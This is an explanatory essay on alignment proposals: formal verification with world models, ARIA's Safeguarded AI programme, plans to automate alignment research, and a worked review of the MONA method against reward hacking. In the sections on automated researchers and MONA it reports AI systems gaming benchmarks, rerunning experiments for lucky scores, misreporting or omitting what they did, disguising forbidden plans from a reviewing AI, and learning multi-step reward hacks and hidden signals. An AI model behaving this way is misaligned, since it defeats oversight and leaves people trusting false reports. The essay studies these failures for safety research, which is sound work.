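The car never drives faster than 10 metres per second, so it always stops within 5 + 10 = 15 metres. This proves that it meets the specification.

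When it rains, the brakes are half as effective, and the car needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres to stop. It hits an obstacle 20 metres away at 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres per hour. Every step of the proof is correct, but the model has no variable for the weather.

The designers could assume that the road is always wet and limit the car to 8.8 metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution where it is feasible. The limit makes the car slower on dry days, and the designers will set it only if somebody thinks of rain.

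Other omissions are harder to foresee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that results from road tests may stop applying if people get used to self-driving cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof has the same weakness. If drivers learn that the car always brakes and start pulling out 10 metres in front of it, even the slower car will hit them on a dry road. Traffic records from before the car's introduction would not have shown this.

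### How good the model has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all the future effects that matter to the specification, in enough detail for the system's intended use, but it can leave out the rest. They rank possible models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, a model that human experts have fully audited ranks higher, and one proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics ranks higher still.

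People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. This avoids the need to predict people, but a wide enough range rules out useful work. For example, no moving car can be proved safe if other drivers might pull out at any distance.

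The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a plan of 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing without a model error is 99.9% if the error rate per step, ε, is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand. The formula shows how accurate the model must be, but someone still has to estimate ε, and the designers who forgot about rain would have estimated it far too low.

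Dalrymple and colleagues give three reasons to think that good enough models are attainable. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, as described above. The second is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. That seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that people can't audit. The third is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can read a list of assumptions and ask whether they account for rain. But a test on real roads can reveal the effect of rain even if nobody has thought of it.

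They also recommend monitoring the system in use and handing control to a trustworthy backup if observations contradict the model. A car that detects that its brakes are weaker than expected could slow down before it reaches an obstacle. This helps when a warning comes before the harm, as long as the backup doesn't depend on the same mistake.

### Objections and replies

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, argues that proving a system safe within a world model still leaves researchers with the problem of showing that the model matches the world: "you've just moved it around a bit". The speaker would rather they spent the time working out which threats matter and why each would or wouldn't happen.

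An objection in the same talk is that even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Checking the system's outputs avoids some of this difficulty. Another answer is to replace the network with something simpler. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of the approach, describes an automated method that turned a network trained to add numbers into an ordinary program. A verification tool then proved the program correct for all numbers. The speaker calls this a toy example.

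In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool gave no guarantee about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

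Dickson thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence can't harm anyone, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a much more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Dalrymple and colleagues do mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, but they also propose an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against the AI verifier but weak against the synthesisers. A synthesiser that refuses to make a fixed list of pathogens needs hardly any biology in its model and no simulated bodies, but it doesn't protect against pathogens that aren't on the list.

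Dickson also says that advocates mostly hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition is more modest, since it accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. But that limit also depends on the model of the world.

### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this approach through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

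In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary skills anyway.

A new plan followed in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI into open-source tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes eight new projects, sharing £22 million in funding, that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware.

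ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, not because it had failed to build world models. But cybersecurity needs a much simpler model than most of the original applications do. For many programs, the model only has to describe the processor, the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Power grids, transport and medical devices are still listed as later applications. The programme has therefore not yet tested the claim that critics doubt most, that people can build good enough models of open-ended situations.

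### Proofs become cheap

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. The standard example was seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) says that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026). At the seL4 team's pace of 10,000 lines a year per person, they would take 18,000 person-years to write. Lines are a crude measure,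 since an AI may write longer proofs than a person would and the two projects proved different things, but the fall in human labour is clearly very large.

AI is well suited to writing proofs because its mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that a small, verified program rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. The other two components have no such check. A proof checker would accept the proof of the car's safety even if the model wrongly left out rain.

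Making proofs easier to produce therefore leaves most of the difficulty in the model and the specification. Tolmach and Klaus say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck in verifying software has already moved there. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary. But Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate "into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proving scales up. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs much more than with models.

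AI may help with models too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI write the models as readable programs, criticise specifications and look for cases where two specifications disagree. An AI reviewer might well ask about rain, but people would have no mechanical way to confirm that it had asked about everything important.

### Where verified software fails

Ordinary software shows what can go wrong when the model is fairly simple. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

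| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The researchers changed seven lines so that a server no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the proving program crashed, another tool reported that the software had passed. |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. |

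The developers of the first system said the missing rule about duplicates wasn't a bug, because they hadn't meant the specification to cover duplicates. A user who assumed it covered them would still have been wrong about what the proof guaranteed.

One verified function built a list of the updates that another computer had missed. If that computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server. The proof did not cover this type of memory, so it remained valid.

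Verification did achieve a lot. Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the notoriously difficult rules that keep the computers in agreement. They also sampled 555 bugs from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems, and 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. They explain that the verified systems had no protocol bugs because a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake.

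The proofs also narrowed the search for bugs. The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, and tests aimed at them could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Carey's small verified module for shutdown commands would need similar tests wherever it connects to the rest of the machine.

### The world model and the three questions

Whether a world model is easier to get right than the original problem depends on what the system does. For a program that reads image files, the model is far easier to get right, so a proof usefully reduces the problem to a simpler one. For an AI that advises governments or runs a company, the model would have to cover how people respond to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that an accurate model of that kind would be an artificial general intelligence, so the proposal comes close to relocating the difficulty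 unless a cautious, rough model is enough.

Designers can allow for small errors in anything they include in the model, for example by assuming the brakes are weaker than expected, but they can't leave a margin for a variable they have forgotten. A capable planner makes this worse, since the plan it chooses may pass the verifier only because the model is wrong.

People can compare a world model's predictions with what happens, but mostly in situations that have already arisen. Cryptographers can invite outsiders to attack a purely mathematical assumption, whereas someone checking a world model has to know about the roads, the drivers and the machine. Dickson adds that even a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A buyer would have to inspect its circuits for defects and hidden changes, and someone using a chatbot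 over the internet has no hardware to inspect.

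## Plans that leave the hard part to AI systems

If AI systems can write 180 million lines of proofs, they might also do the research that other alignment proposals still need, such as finding a better prior or a workable definition of manipulation. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, argued for this in a March 2022 post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that does a useful job. Leike's version was an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. People would need to align only that system, which would then help them align its more capable successors.

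Leike admitted that a system like this might speed up AI development more than alignment research, but answered that machine learning research would probably be automated anyway. That is a reason to think the plan wouldn't make matters worse, but it doesn't explain how alignment research would keep up. In its alignment plan of the same year, OpenAI also conceded that even the least capable models able to help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use if they weren't properly aligned.

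### The alignment MVP

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines an "alignment MVP" as AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one that uses only human researchers and one that goes through an alignment MVP:

1. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, because a weaker system should be no harder to align.
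2. Once they had it, they could finish the work at least as well as before, and faster.
3. They might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence unaided.

The route through the MVP is therefore available whenever the direct route is, and perhaps when it isn't. The argument doesn't show how much easier the MVP is to build. Carlsmith accepts that someone could think building it requires solving almost all of the original problem, but he doubts this because he expects superintelligence to bring difficulties of its own.

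Leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the model the automated research intern he had wanted, according to the newsletter Latent Space. These statements are about AI research in general. On alignment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, concludes that automating research on well-understood failures may be practical soon.

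John Wentworth argued that the most common way of avoiding the hard part of alignment is to leave it to a future AI and try to align only that AI. Other critics say the plan gets AI to do "our alignment homework". Carlsmith replies that nobody says this about AI doing cancer research or writing code, and asks why alignment should be different.

A plan that leaves the hard part to AI systems could be circular. If building the first trustworthy AI researcher takes conceptual advances that people can't make without a great deal of AI help, that help has to come from something other than that researcher. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He is cautiously optimistic that the kind of experimental work people already do will be enough to build the researcher, but he doesn't assume it.

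### Research that only looks good

Both versions of the plan depend on people being able to tell good alignment research from research that only looks good. OpenAI's 2022 plan claimed that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with help from AI.

In the discussion of Leike's post, a commenter used some invented numbers to explain why this might not be enough. Imagine every possible document of 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters of plain text. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ of them look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are actually right. If an AI picks at random from the proposals that look promising, the chance that its choice is right is

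2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 1 / 2¹⁰⁰,

or about one in 10³⁰. The AI would need about 100 bits of selection for truth to make up the difference, where each bit halves the number of candidates without losing any of the right ones. Selecting for appearance can't provide them, because all 2²⁰⁰ proposals have already passed that test.

Another reader asked whether all these proposals would really survive a week's study by someone like Paul Christiano. The commenter agreed that longer reviews would reject more of them, and offered some guesses. If 2¹⁰⁰ proposals are right in every case, the chances are:

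| Length of review | Proposals that still look right | Chance that a random one is right |
|---|---|---|
| A quick check during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| A day of an expert's time | 2²⁵⁰ | 1 in 10⁴⁵ |
| A month | 2²⁰⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The exact figures don't matter. Being right is an extra condition on top of looking right, and in a very large set of documents, that condition can rule out nearly all the ones that look right.

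One objection is that the same count applies to people, which would imply that almost every convincing proposal a human researcher writes is wrong. One participant thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true". Honest researchers test their ideas and drop the ones that fail instead of picking documents at random, so what they write comes from a tiny part of the 2²⁰⁰ documents, where right answers are much more common. The commenter who made the count accepted this and said that an AI that worked the way the most truthful people do would be good enough.

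The way an AI works matters as much as the review. Suppose 10 of a researcher's 100 proposals are right, and reviewers accept 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of the accepted proposals are then right. Now suppose an AI is also right 10 times in 100, but training has rewarded it for pleasing reviewers, so they accept 9 of its 10 good proposals and 81 of its 90 bad ones. Only 10% of the accepted proposals are then right, the same share as before the review.

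The counting argument shows that a convincing result is weak evidence if the AI may have been aiming only to convince. It doesn't establish that AI research will be bad, because it leaves out how the AI produces its proposals. People have some insight into their own thinking and can explain it to colleagues, and a whole train of thought is harder for them to fake than a conclusion. A critic in the same discussion argued that this may not hold for an AI that thinks very differently from people, since it might be easier for the AI to fake a humanlike explanation than to reason that way.

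Leike thought that unaided people probably couldn't reliably reject every bad proposal, though they might manage it for the first useful systems. He was more hopeful about people with AI assistants. He also pointed out that reviewers can reject many good proposals, since an AI can always write more, as long as they accept very few bad ones.

Participants also disagreed about whether checking is easier than inventing. One said there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took about a tenth as much effort as learning what makes a cipher good, and noted that nobody has proved AES secure. Both can be right, because checking may be easy only after decades of finding out what to check for.

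### Scores, experiments and arguments

How hard it is to check alignment research depends on the research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | How people check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a score improves. | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Ordinary empirical science | They interpret experiments, make predictions and test them. | Working out what happens inside a trained network |
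| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it. | Judging an overall plan for making superintelligence safe |

Scores make it easy to try many ideas, but AI systems can exploit them. Experimental science needs more judgement, though Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about it because scientists in fields such as physics and biology have made clear progress and often come to agree. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve the same checking problems in other sciences, since they want AI to help cure diseases.

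Conceptual research worries him most. Philosophers and political thinkers have made some progress, but they still disagree about a great deal, and no experiment settles their disputes. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good. If the goal is an AI that matches the best human experts, someone has to decide who those experts are.

His plan is to automate experimental work first, then use it to find better ways to check conceptual work. Thousands of automated researchers could test forms of debate, study how honesty in one subject carries over to another, and develop tools for reading a model's internal workings. If people can't tell whether an argument is sound, they may still be able to learn whether the AI that produced it is trustworthy.

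Carlsmith agrees that aligning a superintelligence takes deep understanding. Critics may object that experiments can't supply the necessary understanding of minds and values. In response, he asks how much of what engineers know about rockets and nuclear reactors came from arguments that nobody could test. The answer is presumably very little. He still expects the full path to safe superintelligence to include some conceptual work that can't be tested in advance.

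So far this assumes the AI isn't scheming, which here means deliberately working against people to gain power. A schemer might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems capable of this work may not be schemers, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. If they are, he suggests trying to detect and prevent the scheming. As a temporary and dangerous last resort, people could use possible schemers only for research they can check very thoroughly. That would exclude most conceptual work, where a hidden flaw would be hardest to find.

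### Ten problems with a score

Chen and colleagues chose problems where success could be measured. They built teams of five AI researchers, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, and gave each team one alignment failure to reduce in a small open model. The ten failures included flattering users, deception, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each AI researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It then saw its score, shared its findings with the others, and tried again, continuing for up to 48 hours.

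For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The team tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which favors methods that help on every benchmark. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30%. If the method makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is zero.

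Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for flattery, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in a reward. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and mostly to conversations in which another AI invented new situations to provoke bad behaviour. When an AI researcher worked towards only one benchmark, its method didn't generalise. Using a variety of benchmarks therefore seems to have helped considerably in separating real improvements from apparent ones.

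Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The AI teams overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score was typically off by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Surprisingly, AI researchers that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

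The experiment closest to Leike's plan used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. The result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well the method works.

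Chen and colleagues give three reasons for choosing these problems. Public benchmarks already measure them, human researchers' limited time slows progress on them, and they are fairly safe to automate because researchers can check the results against a benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. On harder problems, an AI's mistakes could get past the people checking its work, as Bowkis and colleagues have argued.

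People still had to choose the benchmarks, and they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each one before using it. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of around 11 points. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed, so a reader could not have detected the decline from the safety scores and the list of passes alone.

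A monitor also caught the AI researchers cheating with 39 of the 1,601 methods. Most often they tested the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed proposals. None of these methods became a team's reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

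### Harder research tasks

AI models do less well when they have to take a research project further by themselves. Owen and Bye, at the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved at most 15% of the published method's gains, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable achieved none.

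Both models wrote as if they had succeeded, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Neither made clear how much of its method came from earlier work. Owen and Bye had to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of automating research. This project also had a numerical score, so a score protects people only if they control how the AI obtains it.

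In October 2026, Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own everyday work, including designing research, with one attempt at each and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers too tightly. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra reported this as an important finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the finding would have had no reason to doubt it.

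*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar test of newer models in November. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This last weakness matters most for Leike's hope that AI assistants will help people judge research, because an assistant with that bias would favour the proposals that most need scrutiny. Debate might help by giving a second AI a reason to attack those proposals, but it still needs a good judge.

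These tests cover AI and policy research, not alignment research specifically, and models are improving quickly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political science, the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. It also mentions a broader analysis claiming that AI is already better than human experts at judging which experiments to run. If so, today's weaknesses may not last. But judging experiments well is different from reporting them honestly, and Sol and Fable knew what their repeated runs were doing.

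### AI researchers and the three questions

Judging alignment research is much easier than solving alignment when a varied set of benchmarks measures the result. Leaving this kind of research to AI makes the problem easier, and the benefits are already visible. But judging an argument about a superintelligence that nobody has built may take most of the understanding that the research is supposed to provide. Wentworth's charge is still fair for research that depends on such arguments, unless experiments on today's systems teach people how to tell which AI systems to trust as researchers.

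A mistake in one experiment does little harm if later experiments expose it. A mistake about whether the AI doing the research is trustworthy is far more serious, because it affects everything the system produces, including its reviews of other research and its training of successors. Generating more proposals can also make a small blind spot worse, because reviewers who pick the most convincing of a thousand proposals are more likely to pick one that exploits what they tend to overlook.

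People can test an AI researcher by asking it questions that they know the answers to but it doesn't, as Owen and Bye did. Such questions go out of date quickly. By the time Owen and Bye finished writing up their results, newer models had probably seen the published method in their training data. Conceptual questions are even harder to use as tests, because alignment researchers would first have to agree on the answers.

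## How a reviewer can find where the difficulty went

Plans that rely on AI researchers need people who can tell a sound alignment proposal from one that only looks sound. Anyone deciding whether to fund or adopt one of the other proposals needs the same skill. A reviewer can use at least five methods to look for a component that contains more of the difficulty than its designers admit. With any of them, the reviewer can still miss a real fault or reject a good idea.

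### Asking where the work happens

tsvibt suggests putting five questions to the designers:

1. What smarter-than-human work will the system do, and which parts of it do that work, and when?
2. How does it become able to do the work, and when does it gain understanding it didn't have before?
3. How does it organise its thinking and actions so as to have large effects on the world?
4. What determines the direction in which it pushes the world, and where did that come from?
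5. Where do human operators have to make judgments, and how much depends on them?

The reviewer asks the designers how the scheme handles the difficulty, writes down the answer, objects to one part of the scheme, and asks again. Suppose the designers say human judges will catch deception. When the reviewer asks how, they say an AI assistant will point it out. When the reviewer asks why the assistant is honest, they say human judges trained it. Because the answer keeps changing, the difficulty may be hidden in the scheme.

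The test takes little time and no mathematics, but it fails some good ideas and can pass a bad one. For example, "The designers supply a correct prior over human preferences" passes because it is a fixed answer, even though nobody knows how to do it.

### Replacing the component with a perfect one

Yudkowsky's remark that wishing is superfluous with a genie that shares all your values suggests another test. The reviewer picks a component the scheme depends on and imagines a perfect version of it without the rest of the scheme. If that component alone would solve the original problem, the designers have probably assumed what they were supposed to provide. A perfect prior over human preferences, for example, would leave little need for an off switch. Perfect wiring for a shutdown button, however, would not solve the problem alone, because the machine might still stop people from reaching the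 button.

The test is too harsh if the proposal can work with an imperfect component. For example, a judge who could recognise the right answer to any question would make debate unnecessary, but debate needs only a judge who can settle small disputes. The reviewer should therefore repeat the test with a component that is only as good as the proposal requires.

The test can also be too lenient. A perfect model of the world wouldn't solve alignment by itself, because it doesn't specify what people want, but building one may be just as hard as solving alignment.

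### Putting a small error into it

Carey tested the assistance game by reversing one sign in the machine's calculations. A reviewer can test any sufficiently precise proposal in the same way, by working out what it guarantees when the component is right, then making the component slightly wrong and working out the guarantee again. If the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error, the designers can compensate with a margin of safety. If it collapses, as utility indifference does in the crane example, they need a component with no errors.

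The result depends on which errors the reviewer introduces. Random noise is the easiest to add, but it may be the least dangerous kind of error, since a capable system can look for the few cases where the component is wrong. A proposal that still works under random noise also needs testing with the errors a system would gain most from exploiting.

### Proposing and refuting

A reviewer can use Christiano's research procedure of alternating between inventing a method and looking for a plausible story in which it fails. He also counts a method as a failure if it can't compete with unsafe alternatives.

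The failure stories need checking as well. One of Christiano's methods searches for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict what a camera will show. In his failure story, the model describes the world atom by atom. People can use it to predict the video, but they never learn higher-level facts, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano then noticed that the story was impossible as told, because a computer can't simulate a situation that includes itself in full detail. He found a less extreme version that avoided this problem and went back to improving the method.

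Some software writes programs in much the same way. Suppose it has to find a program that works for every possible input:

1. It writes a program that works for every input on a list, which starts empty.
2. It searches for an input that makes the program fail.
3. If there is no such input, it stops. Otherwise it adds the input to the list and returns to step 1.

This is efficient because the software never has to consider every program and every input together. Christiano's proposals correspond to the programs, and his plausible futures correspond to the inputs. The comparison fails at step 3 because software can prove, for some kinds of program, that no failing input exists, while a reviewer who can't think of another failure story may just have run out of ideas.

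Christiano accepts any plausible story as a counterexample, however unlikely. Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, adapts the method to probabilities. A "Builder" argues that a plan will probably work, and to dismiss a counterexample as improbable, must state the assumption that makes it so. A "Breaker" can reply with a plausible case in which an assumption is false, or a case in which every assumption is true and the plan still fails. An unlikely counterexample can still be serious if it suggests many others like it. Demski wants the two to cooperate, and prefers counterexamples that rule out many similar plans.

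Turner objected that people who play this game keep treating speculative dangers as settled, until they are working in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". He would rather run experiments to find out whether a danger is real. Demski replied that running an experiment can be the Builder's next move. Turner agreed that he was criticising the way people usually play the game, not the ideal version. Demski admitted that he is biased against such experiments, because he doesn't see how to generalise from today's systems to much more capable ones.

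### Writing down who has tested what

A reviewer can add a register of assumptions to a safety case such as the one for debate. For every assumption, the register lists what happens if it is false, who has tested it and what they found. An assumption tested only by the proposal's inventors deserves more suspicion than one that outsiders have tried to break.

A register also shows how many assumptions can fail before the whole argument fails. Demski calls this number the safety margin. Suppose a plan has three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true. If the safety argument needs all three, it holds with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%. If there are three arguments, each needing a different pair of assumptions, at least one argument holds whenever at least two assumptions are true, which has a probability of 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%. Demski warns that people can easily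 inflate the margin by counting weak arguments. The 97% figure would also be lower if the assumptions tended to fail together.

The greatest weakness of a register is that nobody can enter an assumption they haven't noticed.

### A worked review: MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, January 2025) proposes a training method for cases where people can't tell that an AI agent is misbehaving. The method deals with reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Reward hacks can be single-step, needing only one bad action, or multi-step, needing at least two actions that work together, such as blocking a camera and then breaking a rule out of its sight.

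In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming task and then earned a reward for writing code that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts rewards from later steps as well as the current one, so the agent learned to write correct but very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the task.

MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It judges each action only by

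immediate reward + the overseer's approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and simple tests 0.8 on this measure, and the code then earns 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against simple ones. Ordinary training compares 1.5 with 1.8, so the agent writes simple tests. MONA compares 0.9 with 0.8, so it writes thorough ones. In the real experiment, the MONA agent earned less reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

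Farquhar and colleagues state their assumptions openly. They intend to reduce multi-step hacking to single-step hacking, which designers must then prevent by other means, such as scalable oversight. They think single-step hacking is easier to prevent, and they call their argument for this pragmatic. The argument requires designers to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. The approval must also reflect what the overseer expects to happen, not what actually happens. They did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose capacity for harm they considered limited.

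The five questions produce these answers:

| Question | MONA's answer | Is the answer fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work? | The agent, using long plans whose steps make sense to the overseer | Yes |
| Where do its abilities come from? | Largely from earlier training, in the case of a language model | Yes, but MONA doesn't control that training |
| How does it have large effects? | Through many approved steps, none of them dangerous alone | No, because nobody knows how small the steps of a superhuman agent must be |
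| What sets its direction? | The immediate reward and the overseer's approval | Only if earlier training hasn't given it other aims |
| Where do people judge? | At every step of training, directly or through a model of their approval | Yes |

MONA requires much less than a perfect overseer, though it can look like a relocation when a reviewer imagines replacing its overseer with a perfect one. A perfect overseer would always know the long-term value of every action, and could train a safe agent by ordinary methods. Farquhar and colleagues instead gave ordinary agents and MONA agents the same imperfect feedback, and only the ordinary agents learned multi-step hacks. An overseer of that quality was therefore not enough without the rest of the method.

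Different kinds of small errors in the approval have very different effects. In the invented example, an overseer who overrates simple tests by more than 0.1 will make the MONA agent write them too. Farquhar and colleagues tested random errors in a grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole under a camera. These errors made the agent less likely to finish the task, but letting it plan a few steps further ahead restored good performance without hacking.

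The MONA paper also tested approval based on results. An agent had to summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and a frozen copy of a model then made the loan decision. When approval depended on that decision, the agent learned to convey the nationality through the summary's tone. MONA can tolerate a lot of noise, but it can fail if information about outcomes leaks into the approval.

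*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the grid world with models trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, an ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time, while a MONA agent with ideal approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent didn't hack either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's longest run had about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have had time to learn the task. An agent that can hardly do the task also has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer prevents it.

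Farquhar and colleagues supply most of the failure stories for the propose-and-refute procedure themselves:

- *A hack in one step.* The agent writes code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The designers can respond by improving their oversight of single steps.
- *An overseer who asks for help.* An overseer who can't judge a step might consult a prediction market. Traders who notice a hidden nationality will predict a high reward without mentioning the cheating, and the overseer will approve. The designers can make the overseer rely on their own understanding, but this restricts what the agent can learn.
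- *A rival with fewer scruples.* Ordinary training can discover strategies like "Move 37", which top Go players took for a blunder when the program AlphaGo played it. MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. The designers accept this cost where measures of success are unreliable, but a competitor may not.
- *Aims from elsewhere.* A model may already have long-term aims before MONA training starts. The method removes one incentive to hack but doesn't guarantee that the model won't.

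The register would then look like this:

| Assumption | Who has tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring later rewards removes the incentive for multi-step hacks | Farquhar and colleagues, with a proof and three environments | Supported |
| Approval must not depend on outcomes | Farquhar and colleagues, by breaking the rule | Hacking returned |
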